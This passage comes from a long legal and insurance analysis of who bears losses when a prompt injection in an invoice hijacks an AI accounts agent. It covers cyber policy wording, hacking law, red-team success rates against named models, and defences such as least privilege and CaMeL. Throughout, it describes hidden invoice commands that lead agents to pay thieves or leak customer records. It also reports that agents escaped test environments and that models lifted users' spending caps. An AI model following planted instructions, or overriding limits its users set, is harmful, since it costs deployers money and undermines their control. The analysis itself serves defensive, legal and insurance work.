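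The judge used the language of both deception and intrusion. He wrote that the plaintiff meant to "mislead" whatever AI tool a reader might use. He also described an attempt to "capture a tool" and to smuggle in an instruction so that the system would treat it as coming from its operator. An insurer could quote the first description and a policyholder the second, but neither quotation would carry much weight, because this is an unpublished order about a litigant's duty of candour. The judge compared the text to a secret message to the court that the other side could not answer, so he was protecting the human participants in the case.

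### What a claims investigator would need

The judge found the hidden text because two of the filings seemed to have more white space than the plaintiff's others, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. A company that keeps only a printout or scan of a false invoice may lose the hidden words and, as a result, its best argument for computer fraud.

An investigator would start with the original email and attachment. She would also need the exact text that the software passed to the model, including the deployer's standing instructions, and a timed log of the agent's actions. The log should show whether the agent changed the bank details before or after it processed the suspicious passage, and whether it skipped a check it normally carried out. Any explanation the model produced is weaker evidence, because an agent may write that a supplier has changed banks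 when it was actually following a command in the suspicious passage.

The most useful evidence would come from rerunning the agent, with payments disabled, on altered copies of the invoice. She would run each version many times because a model's output can vary. Suppose the invoice contained both a false notice of new bank details and a hidden command. The invented figures below illustrate how the results could distinguish between the two explanations.

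| Version of the invoice | Attempts to pay the thief in 100 runs, if the command was responsible | Attempts to pay the thief in 100 runs, if the false notice was responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70 | 70 |
| Command removed, notice kept | 5 | 65 |
| Notice removed, command kept | 65 | 5 |

She could also give the notice to experienced accounts staff, mixed in with other invoices, and see how many would pay it. If the agent attempted the payment only when both passages were present, the tests would not settle the matter. Under a policy like SJ Computers', where a loss cannot count as both computer fraud and social-engineering fraud, the parties would have to argue about which passage mattered more.

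These tests require the same model, settings and connected software the distributor used on the day of the theft. The developer may have replaced the model since then, and if a newer version resists the command, that is only weak evidence of how the older one behaved. The developer may also hold the only complete log. It has reason to be careful about sharing the log, because proof that a hidden command controlled the agent would help the distributor's insurance claim and could later support a lawsuit against the developer.

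## What cyber policies, AI endorsements and AI exclusions say

Even if an investigator proves that a hidden command caused the payment, the distributor needs a policy that covers such a loss. Its crime policy may pay little or nothing, so the distributor will also check its cyber policy. Most cyber wording predates AI agents. A few insurers have added terms that name prompt injection, while others have drafted exclusions for any claim that involves AI.

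### The usual trigger

A cyber insurer owes nothing until a trigger, which is an event defined in the policy, occurs. The usual triggers are a security failure and a data breach. Coalition (2026), a firm that arranges cyber insurance and places the risk with larger insurers, issued a policy to the town council of Barton-upon-Humber in England. The policy defines a security failure as a failure of the security of the council's computer systems that has one of several results, including altered data and access or use "in a manner that is not authorised by you".

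An agent can cause a loss without obviously meeting that definition. The distributor's agent logged in to the bank with credentials the distributor had given it, and changed a supplier record that it had permission to change. Bennett and King (2025), in *Deepfakes and Insurance Policy Hot Takes*, warn that an attacker can use prompt injection to extract data "without any breach or unauthorized access", and that a policy that requires either one may then not pay. Both are lawyers who represent policyholders, so their warning would be useful to an insurer disputing a claim.

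The customer-records variant is easier to fit under a cyber policy. The council's policy defines a data breach as a disclosure of personal information that the council did not authorise, and a security failure is only one way that can happen. A deployer that lets its agent send email has not authorised it to send customer files to a thief. A policy that covers only breaches caused by unauthorised access would be more open to dispute.

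Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story from August, reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their policy wording. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked companies' computers, and insurers were asking whether an autonomous AI system fits a policy's definition of an attacker. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the specialist AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases have "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use".

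Prompt injection raises only the second of these difficulties, the definition of "access". The thief is a human criminal who meets any definition of an attacker, but the only credentials involved are the deployer's own. The distributor would therefore gain little from a new definition of "attacker", but a new definition of "access" could determine whether its claim succeeds.

### Whether the thief gained unauthorised access

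If a policy doesn't define "unauthorised access", lawyers are likely to borrow from the law on hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or who "exceeds authorized access". The Supreme Court interpreted the second phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was supposed to use only for work. The Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to obtain that information, whatever his purpose. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a particular part of a system. It left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier or can also be a term in a contract.

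An insurer would argue that the thief bypassed no access controls. The distributor invited the public to email invoices, and the thief emailed one. Only the agent opened the supplier file and the bank account, and it had permission to do so. The thief used an open channel for a bad purpose, which looks much like what the sergeant did. The insurer could also cite *Amazon v. Perplexity*, where the court did not count sending instructions to a user's browser as access.

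The distributor would reply that access to the mailbox is the wrong thing to look at. The thief was not authorized to access the supplier file, the bank account or the customer database, and he got into all three through the agent. Under existing American criminal law, someone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if he did it himself is punishable as if he had done it, even if whoever carried it out is innocent.

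The distributor's best precedent is *Morris*, from 1991. Robert Morris, a graduate student, had released a worm that spread across the early internet, getting into some computers through flaws in an email program and in another program that answered enquiries from anyone. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction because he had not used either program for anything related to its intended function, but had found holes that gave him a special way in. Hidden text that takes over an accounts agent also has little to do with the intended function of an invoice mailbox. *Morris* helps less with a false notice of new bank details, which is a dishonest but fairly normal use of the mailbox. After *Van Buren*, a court might also be wary of any test that seems to depend on purpose, though Morris, unlike the sergeant, exploited a technical flaw.

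Another part of the Act avoids the dispute because it does not mention access. It punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage includes harm to the integrity of data, so the altered account number seems to qualify. This would help a policyholder more if its policy lists altered data among its triggers, as the council's does, than if it covers only unauthorised access.

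English law gives the distributor's argument more support. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure unauthorised access to data, even if he does not enter the system himself. The fact that a mailbox is open to incoming email does not fully defeat the argument either, because the High Court held in 2006 that a mailbox owner consents to ordinary email but not to messages meant to disrupt the system. That case concerned a teenager who had sent about five million emails to his former employer.

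The distributor seems to have the better argument about a hidden command, and the insurer seems to have the better one about a false notice. But an insurance claim does not depend on whether the thief could be convicted. Courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused and doubts about an insurance policy in favour of the policyholder, so a court could acquit the thief of hacking and order the insurer to pay without contradicting itself.

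### An endorsement that names prompt injection

An insurer can avoid this argument by defining its terms. Coalition (2024) announced an AI endorsement in March of that year, mainly in response to criminals who use AI to attack companies. The version in the council's policy also covers attacks on the policyholder's own AI. It adds an "AI security event" to the definitions of security failure and data breach, and defines it as a failure of security "caused by any artificial intelligence technology", including through "prompt injection exploits".

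Under this wording, the insurer would struggle to deny that prompt injection is a security failure just because nobody stole a password. The event must still produce one of the listed results. Altered bank details are altered data, and sending customer files to a thief is a use of the system that the policyholder did not authorise. The customer-records variant is therefore covered. The council's policy would pay up to £250,000 for claims by the people affected and, under a separate limit, up to £250,000 for responding to the breach.

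The stolen payment is covered too, but for much less. The council can recover stolen money only if there was a "funds transfer fraud", not just a security failure. Cover for such fraud is limited to £62,500, a quarter of the policy's main limit. Under a policy with the same proportions and a main limit of $1 million, the distributor would recover at most $250,000 of its $600,000.

The definition of funds transfer fraud suits an agent better than the Travelers wording in the SJ Computers case. It requires a fraudulent electronic instruction, sent to the policyholder or its bank, that impersonates the policyholder or one of its vendors, business partners or existing clients. It does not require an employee to have believed the instruction. A fraudulent invoice in a regular supplier's name therefore meets the definition whether a clerk or an agent processes it. The cover also applies to money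 the policyholder holds for others, so a firm could use it to replace clients' money. But if an agent pays a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions to do so, and those instructions impersonated nobody, the loss appears to fall outside the definition.

The limit also depends on whether the distributor was paying or being paid. Suppose the hidden text leads the distributor's agent to put the thief's account number on invoices to customers, who then pay the thief. Under the policy, this is "invoice manipulation", and the policyholder is covered for the cost of goods it cannot collect payment for, up to the full £250,000. The false invoices must be a direct result of a security failure, so the mention of prompt injection could be worth a lot of money here.

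Coalition's *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) distinguishes AI as a "vector", the route by which a threat such as a deepfake arrives, from AI as a "peril", the cause of the loss, as when an agent deletes a database. In both cases, Coalition says, "AI is a tool of the business" and the policy should respond as it would to a human failure.

A bank calls the agent a tool to leave the loss with its customer, whereas Coalition uses the same description to move the loss to the insurer, because a company buys insurance partly against its own failures. Read literally, the description could hurt a policyholder, since an insurer could argue that a company's use of its own tool was authorised. The express reference to prompt injection should prevent that argument.

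Coalition's examples are clearer about data than about money. *AI Advancements Are Reshaping Cyber Insurance Coverage* says that a security failure has occurred when an attacker tricks a hospital chatbot into revealing patients' records. In the article that calls AI a tool of the business, Coalition's example of a covered funds transfer involves no agent. An employee wires $100,000 after hearing an imitation of the finance chief's voice. These are marketing materials, and coverage depends on the policy itself. Since April 2025 Coalition has also sold a newer policy form to many American customers, who should check its definitions rather than rely on the council's.

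Beazley launched its own AI "clarifying endorsement" for cyber customers in September 2026, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026).

### Silent cover and specialist insurance

Most policies have no such endorsement, so the insurer and the policyholder may discover what they agreed only after a loss. Insurers faced a similar problem in 2017, when the NotPetya malware caused enormous losses at companies around the world and some of them claimed under property policies that did not mention cyberattacks. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, responded by requiring property insurers to state whether their policies covered cyber losses. Leung and colleagues think silent AI exposure is following a similar path but is harder to sort out, because AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool a thief used, the product that failed or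 just part of the background.

Three coders compared AI threats with insurance products, judging every combination independently. They used language models to find sources but made the final decisions themselves. When they disagreed, they discussed the evidence, and if they still disagreed, they chose the more conservative answer. They found a position for only 461 of the 1,430 combinations, coding 243 as affirmative cover, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. They coded specialist products from Armilla, Munich Re, AIUC and Testudo as affirmative for both direct and indirect prompt injection.

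Leung and colleagues counted a product as affirmative if the insurer's public materials named the threat or used wording broad enough to include it. They call their count of affirmative cover an upper bound because signed policies may be narrower. For example, a coder could correctly record that the council's policy names prompt injection, but the record would not show that the policy's limit for stolen money is only a quarter of its main limit.

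The amount of advertised cover also does not match the amount of harm. In a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, Leung and colleagues found none involving model drift, a gradual decline in a model's performance, although seven products claim to cover it. Only three products claim to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Leung and colleagues expect cyber policies to remain the main cover for prompt injection, with specialist AI insurance as a supplement.

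Armilla has sold AI liability insurance since April 2025, and raised its maximum cover to $25 million in January 2026. It mentions "AI Agent Failures" in its public materials. AIUC, a start-up that audits agents against its own standard, advertises cover of up to $50 million and mentions data leakage. Either product could help a deployer whose customers sue it over leaked records. But liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others, so neither product would normally replace the distributor's own $600,000. Either might do so indirectly if the developer had bought it and had to compensate the distributor.

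Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018, works differently. A developer guarantees to its customers that a model will perform to an agreed standard, and Munich Re covers the developer's cost if it does not. Suppose a developer guarantees that its agent will pay 99.9% of invoices correctly. If the distributor's agent processes 10,000 invoices and pays one thief, its accuracy is 99.99%, so the guarantee is met and nobody owes the distributor anything. The guarantee would not help the distributor much unless it specified resistance to planted instructions or limited the size of a single loss.

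AXA XL added a generative-AI endorsement to its cyber insurance in October 2024, aimed at matters such as corrupted training data, infringement claims and breaches of the EU's AI Act. Leung and colleagues also coded it as covering the disclosure of sensitive information, so it may apply to leaked customer records. Nothing suggests that it covers a stolen payment. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report that AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM published in September. The report lists a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output and an outage at an AI provider as losses that involve different policies, but does not specify which policy covers which loss.

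### When clients sue

A bookkeeping firm whose agent mishandled a client's affairs would probably turn first to its errors-and-omissions insurance.

Coalition's standard form covers an error in providing professional services "by you or any person" for whose errors the policyholder is legally liable. An agent is not a person, so the policyholder would argue that the error was its own, either because the agent is its tool or because it carelessly let the agent work unsupervised. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray point out that insurers drafted most such wording for human decision-makers, and it may not clearly extend to a system that acts without human input. Bennett and King advise companies to have their insurers treat an AI's output like that of an insured employee or vendor, so that nobody can dismiss it as a mere product.

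Coalition's form excludes from errors-and-omissions cover any loss or transfer of money in the policyholder's care or control. If the client sues the firm for professional negligence over stolen money, the firm would therefore have to rely on the funds transfer cover, which has a lower limit.

The developer's errors-and-omissions policy may be worth more to the distributor than the distributor's own policy. The form covers claims that a technology product failed "to perform as intended", and no developer intends its agent to follow instructions in strangers' invoices. The exclusion for money in the policyholder's care would not apply, because the developer never held the $600,000. But the insurer would owe only what the developer owed, so the economic loss rule and the cap in the developer's contract would also protect the insurer. The form also excludes any promise that goes beyond ordinary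 skill and care, so a developer that guaranteed complete immunity from prompt injection might have to pay claims under that guarantee itself.

### The exclusions

In January 2026, Verisk, which produces the Insurance Services Office's standard forms, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can attach to general liability policies. One of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for generative AI claims involving bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. Another, CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.

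These policies never covered the distributor's own money, so the exclusions do not affect the $600,000. Leaked records are a closer case, because general liability insurance often covers the "publication" of private material. In 2014 a New York trial judge refused Sony such cover for the theft of PlayStation users' data because hackers, not Sony, had published it. A deployer whose own agent emailed the records could argue that it had published them itself, and the tool reading, which usually works against deployers, would support that argument. CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 would probably defeat it, and many policies already have a separate exclusion for data breaches. The exclusions may matter more for physical injuries. In the case of the engineer injured by a conveyor, a warehouse operator with CG 40 47 in its policy may have to pay her claim itself.

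W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, went further with form PC 51380, filed in late 2025 for directors' and officers', errors-and-omissions and fiduciary liability policies. Leung and colleagues coded it as excluding 39 of their 55 threats. They coded Verisk's exclusions as removing only three, but noted that a court could read "arising out of" much more broadly. Ropes & Gray reports that some of the forms filed by AIG and Berkley bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under such wording, a firm could lose its cover because a client's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint, even if a human turned out to have made the mistake.

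Insurers do not always use the exclusions they file. Several have said publicly that they have no current plans to use theirs, according to Ropes & Gray, but they can add a filed exclusion when a policy comes up for renewal. Most cyber insurers are clarifying their wording instead of excluding AI, Claims Journal reports. Some are discussing exclusions for failures of a single model that cause losses at many companies at once. Others may decide that a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" is not a cyber event. A manipulated agent might fall into this category if the insurer can persuade a court that obeying the wrong text is how language models work.

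| Insurance or exclusion | The distributor's own $600,000 | Customer records sent to a stranger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coalition's policy with its AI endorsement | In, up to the lower limit for transfer fraud | In |
| Armilla and AIUC | Out, unless the developer is insured and liable | Probably in for customers' claims |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Out, unless the developer's guarantee covers it | Out, unless the developer's guarantee covers it |
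| AXA XL's endorsement | Probably out | Probably in |
| Verisk's CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 | No effect, because general liability never covered it | Out of general liability cover |
| W. R. Berkley's PC 51380 | No effect on crime or cyber cover | Out of errors-and-omissions cover; no effect on cyber cover |

### Who benefits from unclear wording

American courts read ambiguous policy wording in the policyholder's favour, under a rule called *contra proferentem*. The policyholder must show that the policy covers its loss, and the insurer must show that an exclusion applies. Both sides have reasonable arguments about whether a thief who plants text gains "unauthorised access", so a policy that leaves the phrase undefined is a good candidate for the rule.

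After the NotPetya malware hit the drug company Merck, it claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action", because the United States had attributed the malware to Russia. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck in 2022 and again on appeal in 2023. The trial judge observed that insurers had known about state-sponsored cyberattacks for years and had not changed the exclusion to mention them. A distributor could make a similar argument about prompt injection, since an insurer that sells a policy in 2026 has had plenty of warning.

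The rule applies only if both readings are reasonable. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the policyholder's reading of an email exclusion as "semantics", and the judges in the Blue Compass case thought "services" was clear enough despite the dictionary definitions. Some American courts also refuse to apply the rule when a large company or its broker negotiated the wording.

English courts rely less on the rule that ambiguous wording is read against the insurer. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court said that the rule had little part to play when a commercial contract's meaning could be found from its words and context, and that judges should not automatically read an insurance exclusion narrowly. English law governs the council's policy, so Coalition's express mention of prompt injection matters more there than it would in an American court inclined to help the policyholder anyway. German law is closer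 to the American approach, because section 305c of the Civil Code resolves doubts about standard terms against whoever supplied them.

The new endorsements may become evidence in disputes over older policies. An insurer with older wording could point to Coalition's endorsement and argue that a company wanting cover for prompt injection should have bought a policy that mentions it. The policyholder could answer that Coalition and Beazley both presented their endorsements as clarifications, which suggests the cover already existed. A court may well give neither argument much weight, since both depend on other companies' contracts.

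## Which party is best placed to prevent the loss

To decide whether the developer's design was defective or the deployer was careless, a court needs to know what each could have done about the $600,000 invoice. The developer can make the model harder to fool and build checks around it, while the deployer can limit what a fooled agent can do. Developers now publish enough test results to show how much their protections achieve.

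### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, contains some of the most detailed recent figures. The security firm Gray Swan ran one of the tests, using 1,804 attacks from public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. In the competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, attacks had to stay concealed as well as succeed. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models, across 37 scenarios that included unintended payments and stolen data.

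An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 with one attempt 0.1% of the time and with 15 attempts 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against most other companies' leading models between 24% and 53% of the time, and against the best competing model 9.2% of the time. Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0% in the scenarios where the model worked through software tools, which are the closest to an agent that handles invoices.

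Gray Swan set these attacks in advance, so the test measures how well a model resists known attacks. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a failure rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The September card reports 4.8% for the same model on a version of the test with 670 more attacks. The added attacks probably explain much of the difference.

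Gray Swan also built an automated attacker that learns from its failures, and trained it against earlier Claude models on the scenarios later used for the test. Anthropic calls this deliberately generous to the attacker, since a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with every attempt. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. The added safeguards are programs that inspect incoming material for planted instructions and, in the browser test, a check on each action before the agent takes it.

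| Setting and attempts | Had the attacks adapted? | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 coding scenarios, 200 attempts each | Yes, to the scenarios | 57% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 13% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| 14 scenarios operating a computer through its screen, 200 attempts each | Yes, to the scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
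| 110 web-browser scenarios, 10 attempts each | Only to an older model | 2.6% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No successes |

Anthropic uses a filter that sends requests that might involve hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test, every successful attack came through that older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. A safeguard against hacking had made the agent easier to manipulate. A deployer may therefore pay for one model and lose money through another, so an investigator would have to find out which model processed the invoice.

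OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Sol a score of 99.99% against direct prompt injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If the second score is the share of attacks that failed, about one in 35 succeeded. A single percentage does not show how the model would hold up against an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI's test is also different from Gray Swan's, so the scores cannot be used to rank the two companies' models.

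### One attempt and many

If *n* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the distributor receives 50 malicious invoices in a year. The chance of at least one theft is about 5% if each invoice has a 0.1% chance of fooling the agent, and about 40% if each has a 1% chance.

Real attempts are not independent. In older results from Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Presumably some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard, so an attacker who had already failed many times was probably facing a hard one.

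Safeguards are also less effective when an attacker can keep trying. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its screen, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the success rate by the 200th attempt to 57.1%. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a buyer learns little from a developer's best result unless it comes from the kind of work the buyer's agent will do.

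A thief can also send one email to many companies. If each email had an independent 0.1% chance of success, sending a thousand would give a 63% chance of fooling at least one agent. But many businesses rent the same few models, so the outcomes would tend to cluster. Most campaigns might fail everywhere, and an occasional one might fool hundreds of agents. If the agent is a standard product, the thief may be able to buy a copy and practise on it. The distributor's logs would then contain only the attempt that worked.

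### Whether developers can remove the weakness

The developers do not say they can prevent the loss. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder noted, and likened it to online scams and social engineering. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar warning the same month by David C, who added that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. That August, the security expert Bruce Schneier had written, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025): "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

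Schneier was writing before the 2026 models, and attack success rates on several tests have fallen a long way since. But a low rate on a test does not guarantee that new attacks will fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues designed new attacks for each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had been published with attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

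Another approach is to design the software so that the model does less harm when it is fooled, as it sometimes will be. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests one such system, called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts facts such as an amount or a date, but cannot act. Conventional software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and applies fixed rules before every action.

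In the invoice case, the first model would write a program that matches the invoice to an order and pays the account on file. The hidden text might completely fool the second model, but that model could only return a wrong value. A rule against paying any account number taken from an email would then stop the theft.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, travel and office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for the same agent without the defence. An earlier version completed 67%. CaMeL also needed nearly three times as much text processing for a typical task, and somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date.

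CaMeL's guarantee depends on those rules. If the distributor tells its agent to pay whatever account appears on each invoice, and no rule forbids it, the agent will pay an invoice that lists a false account number. CaMeL is therefore much better at stopping commands than at stopping false statements.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) developed the idea by building an agent that labels information by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and blocks actions that would break rules about those labels. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) also developed it, describing several simpler designs based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger anything important once an agent has read it. These designs best suit narrow, repetitive work such as paying invoices, so an accounts agent would probably lose less usefulness than a general assistant that has to decide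 what to do next from what it reads.

### What the deployer can do

The deployer cannot retrain the model, but it usually decides what the agent is connected to. Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that an insurer should care less about whether a company uses AI than about what authority the company has delegated, which actions need approval, and which systems the agent may change. A model that poses a modest risk when it drafts letters under supervision may pose a much larger one when it is connected to a payment system.

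The simplest precaution is least privilege, which means giving a program only the powers its task requires. The distributor's agent needed to read invoices and pay suppliers, but not to change suppliers' bank details. If it had lacked that power and could pay only accounts already on file, the hidden text could not have made it send money to the thief's account. The agent might still have paid a real supplier too much or too early, but the distributor would have had a good chance of recovering the money.

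Somebody must then handle genuine changes of bank details. If the distributor has 500 suppliers and a tenth of them change banks each year, that means about one confirmation call a week. Companies were supposed to make these calls long before they used AI agents.

Approval works less well when a person has to approve everything. An employee who clicks "approve" 200 times a day will probably stop reading. If she sees only the agent's summary, she may also be unable to notice a concealed attack. She needs to see the old and new account numbers, taken directly from the supplier file, and to confirm the change without the agent's help.

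A payment limit reduces the loss when everything else has failed. If the distributor had allowed no more than $10,000 in total to any new account in its first two weeks, the thief would have got $10,000 instead of $600,000. A $10,000 limit on each payment would be weaker, because the agent could still send $600,000 in 60 payments. The limit has to be enforced by the bank's system or by software that the agent cannot alter. In the tests at Cornell Tech and Yale, most of the models lifted spending caps that their users had set.

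Preventing the theft of records requires a different precaution. Leung and colleagues adopt Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. They treat this combination as an architectural flaw that needs "controls before coverage", meaning that a business should fix it before seeking insurance. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. A deployer could let one agent read outside email without access to customer files, and let another use the files but write only to each customer's registered address.

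The trifecta describes theft of data better than theft of money, because a thief can steal a payment without learning anything private. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, covers both. Under it, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The distributor's agent had all three, so the rule would have required a person to supervise it.

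Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Small companies may also have little choice about what an agent can access, since a packaged product may offer a single switch that grants access to the whole accounting system. In that case the developer has set the least privilege the deployer can grant.

### How people compare

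A developer accused of selling an unsafe agent might answer that people are worse, and large field studies of phishing partly support this. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Fewer than 2% clicked the link in the least successful message, but about 30% clicked the link in one about a change to the holiday policy. By the end, more than half of the employees had clicked at least once. Training reduced the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

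*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months and found that about a third of them clicked on a dangerous link or attachment at least once. People, like models, become more likely to fail at least once as attackers make more attempts.

These figures are not a sound basis for calling Fable 5.1's 1.0% after 15 attempts excellent or its 57% in the coding test terrible. The studies mostly counted clicks, which are only the first step towards a loss, while the model tests counted completed harmful actions. The employees received ordinary phishing emails, whereas the models faced attacks that experts had selected because they worked or that a program had refined over many attempts. A fair comparison would measure how often accounts staff and AI agents send money to a false account when they receive the same invoices,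 which neither field study did.

Employees tend to fail in different ways from one another, and one who becomes suspicious can warn the rest. At Ernst and Haas, the clerk who had paid two false invoices became suspicious of the third. A thousand copies of one model are likely to share a weakness, and an agent that has just paid a thief may process the next invoice no more cautiously. But a developer can sometimes correct a weakness in every copy within days, while no training course can do the same for every employee.

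### What the evidence means for a claim

A distributor that alleges a design defect can now find possible reasonable alternative designs in the developers' own test results. In the browser test, adding safeguards reduced the number of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 29 to none. A developer that sold a comparable agent without such safeguards would have to explain why it left them out.

The distributor must also show that the safer design would probably have prevented this particular theft. In the coding test, safeguards reduced the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%. If the same proportions applied to the distributor's agent, safeguards would have stopped about 77% of the attacks that otherwise succeeded, so they would probably have prevented the theft. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share fell from 19.5% to 15.8%. At those rates, safeguards would have stopped only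 about 19% of the attacks that otherwise succeeded, and the distributor would fail on this point.

This calculation assumes that the thief tried once. Against a thief who tried 200 times, the safeguards protected Fable 5.1 in only two more of the 40 scenarios, so the developer could reasonably argue that the thief would have succeeded anyway. The calculation also uses a rate from coding tasks, where Anthropic's practice of switching models affected the results. An expert witness would do better to rerun the distributor's own agent with and without the safeguard.

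The date of sale matters too, because courts usually judge a design by what was feasible then. In late 2025, Anthropic published results for browser agents facing an attacker that adapted across 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, the company's older safeguards reduced the rate of successful attacks only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while its improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. A distributor that bought its agent before the improvement would have weaker evidence that better safeguards were available.

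A built-in hold on payments to newly changed accounts avoids these difficulties, because the technology is decades old and the hold works no matter how many times the thief tries.

Because such a simple check was available, the distributor is in a weaker position when the developer blames it for the loss. The same is true of a firm that runs such an agent and is sued by a client who has lost money. After so many public warnings, a deployer can hardly say that it trusted the developer to solve the problem. Choosing a model with a very low failure rate would be evidence of care, but probably not enough if the agent can make payments without limit.

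If the distributor connected a rented model to its bank account itself, it was best placed to prevent the theft, because it chose the permissions and the supplier of the model may not have known that the model was paying invoices. If the distributor instead bought a finished accounts-payable product, the developer was best placed, because it could have built in the confirmation step once and protected every customer, including the many that would never have thought of it. The distributor would then be mainly at fault only if it had switched the step off or ignored it.

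Responsibility for leaked records is harder to assign. An agent that answers customers has to read messages from strangers, look up private information and send replies, so the deployer cannot remove any part of the trifecta without making the agent less useful. The deployer can still limit each conversation to one customer's file if it can verify who is asking. If it cannot, it depends more on the developer's filters, and it cannot reduce their failure rate or easily measure it.

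## What each reading encourages developers, deployers and insurers to do

A rule about who pays for one theft also affects how hard each company works to prevent the next. If an insurer always replaced the distributor's $600,000, the distributor would have less reason to phone suppliers to confirm new bank details, and if the distributor always bore the loss, the developer would have less reason to improve the agent. So we can judge the four readings by the precautions they encourage, as well as by their fit with existing law.

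### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

The best-known test for who should bear a loss comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. He would put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

American courts often judge negligence by the Learned Hand test, under which a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Calabresi and Hirschoff would instead have the court decide which party was in the better position to make that comparison and act on it. The court would make that party pay for the harm and let it decide which precautions are worth taking.

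Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that the idea of a cheapest avoider assumes that either party alone could completely prevent the accident. Precautions against prompt injection only reduce the risk, and the value of one often depends on whether another is in place. Shavell's model allows for this by minimizing *x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*h*, where *x* is what the injurer spends on care, *y* is what the victim spends, *p* is the resulting chance of an accident, and *h* is the harm.

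To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the distributor has a 2% chance each year of losing $600,000 through its agent, an expected annual loss of $12,000. A call-back check, in which the distributor telephones suppliers to confirm new bank details, costs $3,000 a year and cuts that chance to 0.2%. The developer can harden the agent against planted text for $1,000 a year per customer, which halves whatever risk remains.

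| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of theft | Expected loss | Total yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 2% | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Hardening alone | $1,000 | 1% | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| Check alone | $3,000 | 0.2% | $1,200 | $4,200 |
| Both | $4,000 | 0.1% | $600 | $4,600 |

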